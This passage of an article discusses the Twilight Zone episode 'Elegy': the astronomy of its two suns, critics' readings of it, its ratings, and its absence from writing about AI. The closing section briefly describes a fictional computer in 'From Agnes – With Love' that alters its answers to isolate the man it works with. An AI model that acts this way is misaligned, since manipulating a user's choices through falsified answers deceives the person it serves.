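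The reviewer also asked why a cemetery needs Earth's air and climate when its only active resident is a robot. The most likely answer is that living people needed to breathe while they built the town and delivered the bodies.

A better complaint would be that an undertaker could apparently ship bodies to another star system by 1973, only thirteen years after the episode aired.

### The second sun

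Zicree points out that an asteroid 655 million miles from Earth cannot circle two stars. That distance is about seven times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The nearest stars beyond the Sun are about 25 trillion miles away, nearly forty thousand times as far as the asteroid.

Fans who have noticed the problem disagree slightly about where the asteroid would be. TV Tropes puts it near Saturn's orbit, while Theme Ontology compares its distance from Earth with Jupiter's. Great Books Guy correctly puts it between the two orbits. Anything 655 million miles from Earth is between about 560 and 750 million miles from the Sun, whereas Jupiter orbits at about 484 million and Saturn at about 886 million.

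Theme Ontology accepts the two suns and concludes that the men must have left the solar system. But the distance of 655 million miles fits the rest of the plot better. Drifting that far in six months would take an average speed of about 150,000 miles an hour, which is fast but believable for the 2180s. Reaching the nearest stars in that time would mean travelling at more than eight times the speed of light. A nearby asteroid would also have been easier for a funeral company to reach in 1973.

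The plot depends on the second sun, because it is how the astronauts know they aren't on Earth. It may also have kept regular viewers in 1960 from expecting the same twist as "I Shot an Arrow into the Air", which CBS had shown five weeks earlier. In that episode, three astronauts crash on what they think is an asteroid, but it turns out to be Earth.

Sunlight at that distance would be only about a fiftieth as strong as on Earth, so Happy Glades would have needed extra lighting for its farm. The second sun could be a very large lamp, though nothing in the episode suggests that Beaumont had this in mind.

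### Vanity, war and a possible hero

According to B-Movie Cat, Beaumont's son Chris told *Cemetery Dance* magazine that his father used the series to ask philosophical questions "in the guise of a good yarn". Reviewers have three main ideas about what he meant in "Elegy".

Jordan Prejean of the blog The Twilight Zone Vortex reads the episode as satire on vanity. In a passage that B-Movie Cat quotes, Prejean says the cemetery is deliberately absurd, because most people care so much about their self-image that they want to be on display after death, "like a piece of art in a museum." B-Movie Cat agrees and cites Ambrose Bierce's definition of a mausoleum as "the final and funniest folly of the rich." B-Movie Cat also argues, from a Catholic perspective, that status is fine as a by-product of a person's calling but should not be the goal of life or death.

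The comparison to a museum suits the mayor and the beauty queen, who both wanted a crowd to admire them. It suits the honeymoon couple less well, since people don't usually want an audience on their honeymoon. Some of the customers may just have wanted to be happy. Museums also have visitors, and the cemetery seems to have had none for two hundred years.

The A.V. Club's reviewer reads the satire more broadly, as "a parody of the way human beings approach death." In this reading, the dead have no use for buildings, props or admiring dummies, but people build monuments anyway to feel some control over dying. The reviewer also connects the cemetery to Wickwire's claim that there can be no peace where there are men. It helps prove him right, because the men who paid for it are still getting strangers killed long after their own deaths. This is the best point anyone makes for the satirical reading,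 which otherwise does little to explain why the astronauts die.

Great Books Guy instead sees the episode as a grim reminder that mankind could destroy itself in an atomic war. The episode partly supports this reading, since its war takes place in 1985, only twenty-five years after the broadcast. But the astronauts' Earth has recovered, which makes the warning less frightening. The reading fits Beaumont's original story better, because the crew in that version are fleeing the war. Small Screen Scrawls mentions the war only as "one bit of information that comes up".

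The third idea is that Wickwire is almost the hero. The A.V. Club's reviewer thought viewers could easily come away believing this, since Wickwire solves "a rather tricky problem without causing too much fuss." The remark is at least half a joke, and the reviewer was appalled by the last shot. Great Books Guy calls Wickwire "maddeningly cold and inhumane". The case for seeing him sympathetically rests mostly on Kellaway's good manners in the role, but a commenter on JP's countdown thought even those don't work, because the character never quite wins the audience's trust.

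TV Tropes lists the episode under "Bittersweet Ending", on the grounds that the astronauts get what they wanted. This is generous to Wickwire, since the astronauts are dead and get only the appearance of a journey home.

### Scores and lists

Viewers have given the episode respectable ratings. In May 2024, FilmAffinity's page *The Twilight Zone: Elegy* showed an average of 6.5 out of 10 from 213 ratings, a small number for such a famous series. The blogger at PowerPop gave the episode four stars and said it "gets to me when I see it."

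Paste's *Every Episode of The Twilight Zone, Ranked from Worst to Best* also places "Elegy" outside the bottom forty of the show's 156 episodes. That isn't high praise, but Beaumont's Bradbury-like story ranks above Ray Bradbury's only credited episode, "I Sing the Body Electric", which is also about a robot and is in 127th place.

Writers who choose episodes by theme tend to pass over "Elegy". In *The Twilight Zone: The First Mortality Movies TV Series*, Gail Rubin (2025) lists twelve episodes that might start conversations about death and planning for it. Two are by Beaumont, including "Passage on the Lady Anne", which, like "Elegy", features Kellaway. Rubin omits "Elegy", although it is set in a cemetery whose customers carefully planned their own deaths. She invites readers to suggest other episodes.

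*Anxiety in The Twilight Zone* (Byrne, 2021) doesn't mention it either. Maura Byrne of the University of Chicago Library watched the whole first season and found six recurring fears. People fear being alone, dying, having no control over what happens to them, causing their own ruin, being somewhere they don't fit in, and living in a society that has gone mad.

Several of these fit "Elegy". The astronauts don't belong in the cemetery, and Wickwire controls their fate once they accept a drink. But Byrne thinks the series plays most strongly on the fear of destroying oneself, which usually drives its ironic twists. In "The Fever", for example, a man who disapproves of gambling becomes addicted to a slot machine. The astronauts have no comparable fault, since they have to land and they simply accept wine from a polite old man. This may be one reason the episode comes to mind less readily than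 others.

### Writing about AI

Nobody writing about artificial intelligence seems to have used "Elegy", even in 2025 and 2026. This is a little surprising, because the episode is about a robot that kills people while doing its job.

*How do fictional stories illustrate AI misalignment*, on the introductory site AISafety.info, surveys fiction that illustrates misalignment, meaning AI that pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. It covers King Midas, the Sorcerer's Apprentice, genies and golems, then *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Ex Machina*, *The Terminator* and Isaac Asimov's robot stories, but doesn't mention "Elegy" or any other episode of *The Twilight Zone*. It advises readers to treat such stories as illustrations rather than arguments.

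People who connect the series with AI choose other episodes. Daniel Dashnaw Couples Therapy's *The Lonely Machine* (2025) discusses AI partners using "The Lonely", in which a man sentenced to solitary confinement on an asteroid gets a female robot for company. elmerdata's *From Agnes-With Love, 2026* discusses "From Agnes – With Love", in which a computer grows attached to the man who works with it and alters its answers to keep him from seeing other people. The blogger argues that the show's writers predicted how people would talk to AI, but not how it would work.

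In both of those episodes a person has a long relationship with a machine, which makes comparisons with chatbots easy. The astronauts in "Elegy" know Wickwire only briefly, and for part of that time they think he is human. Reviewers also pay the robot little attention. Even in June 2026, with AI constantly in the news, the Small Screen Scrawls reviewer's comparison was to Brainiac, a villain from the Superman comics.
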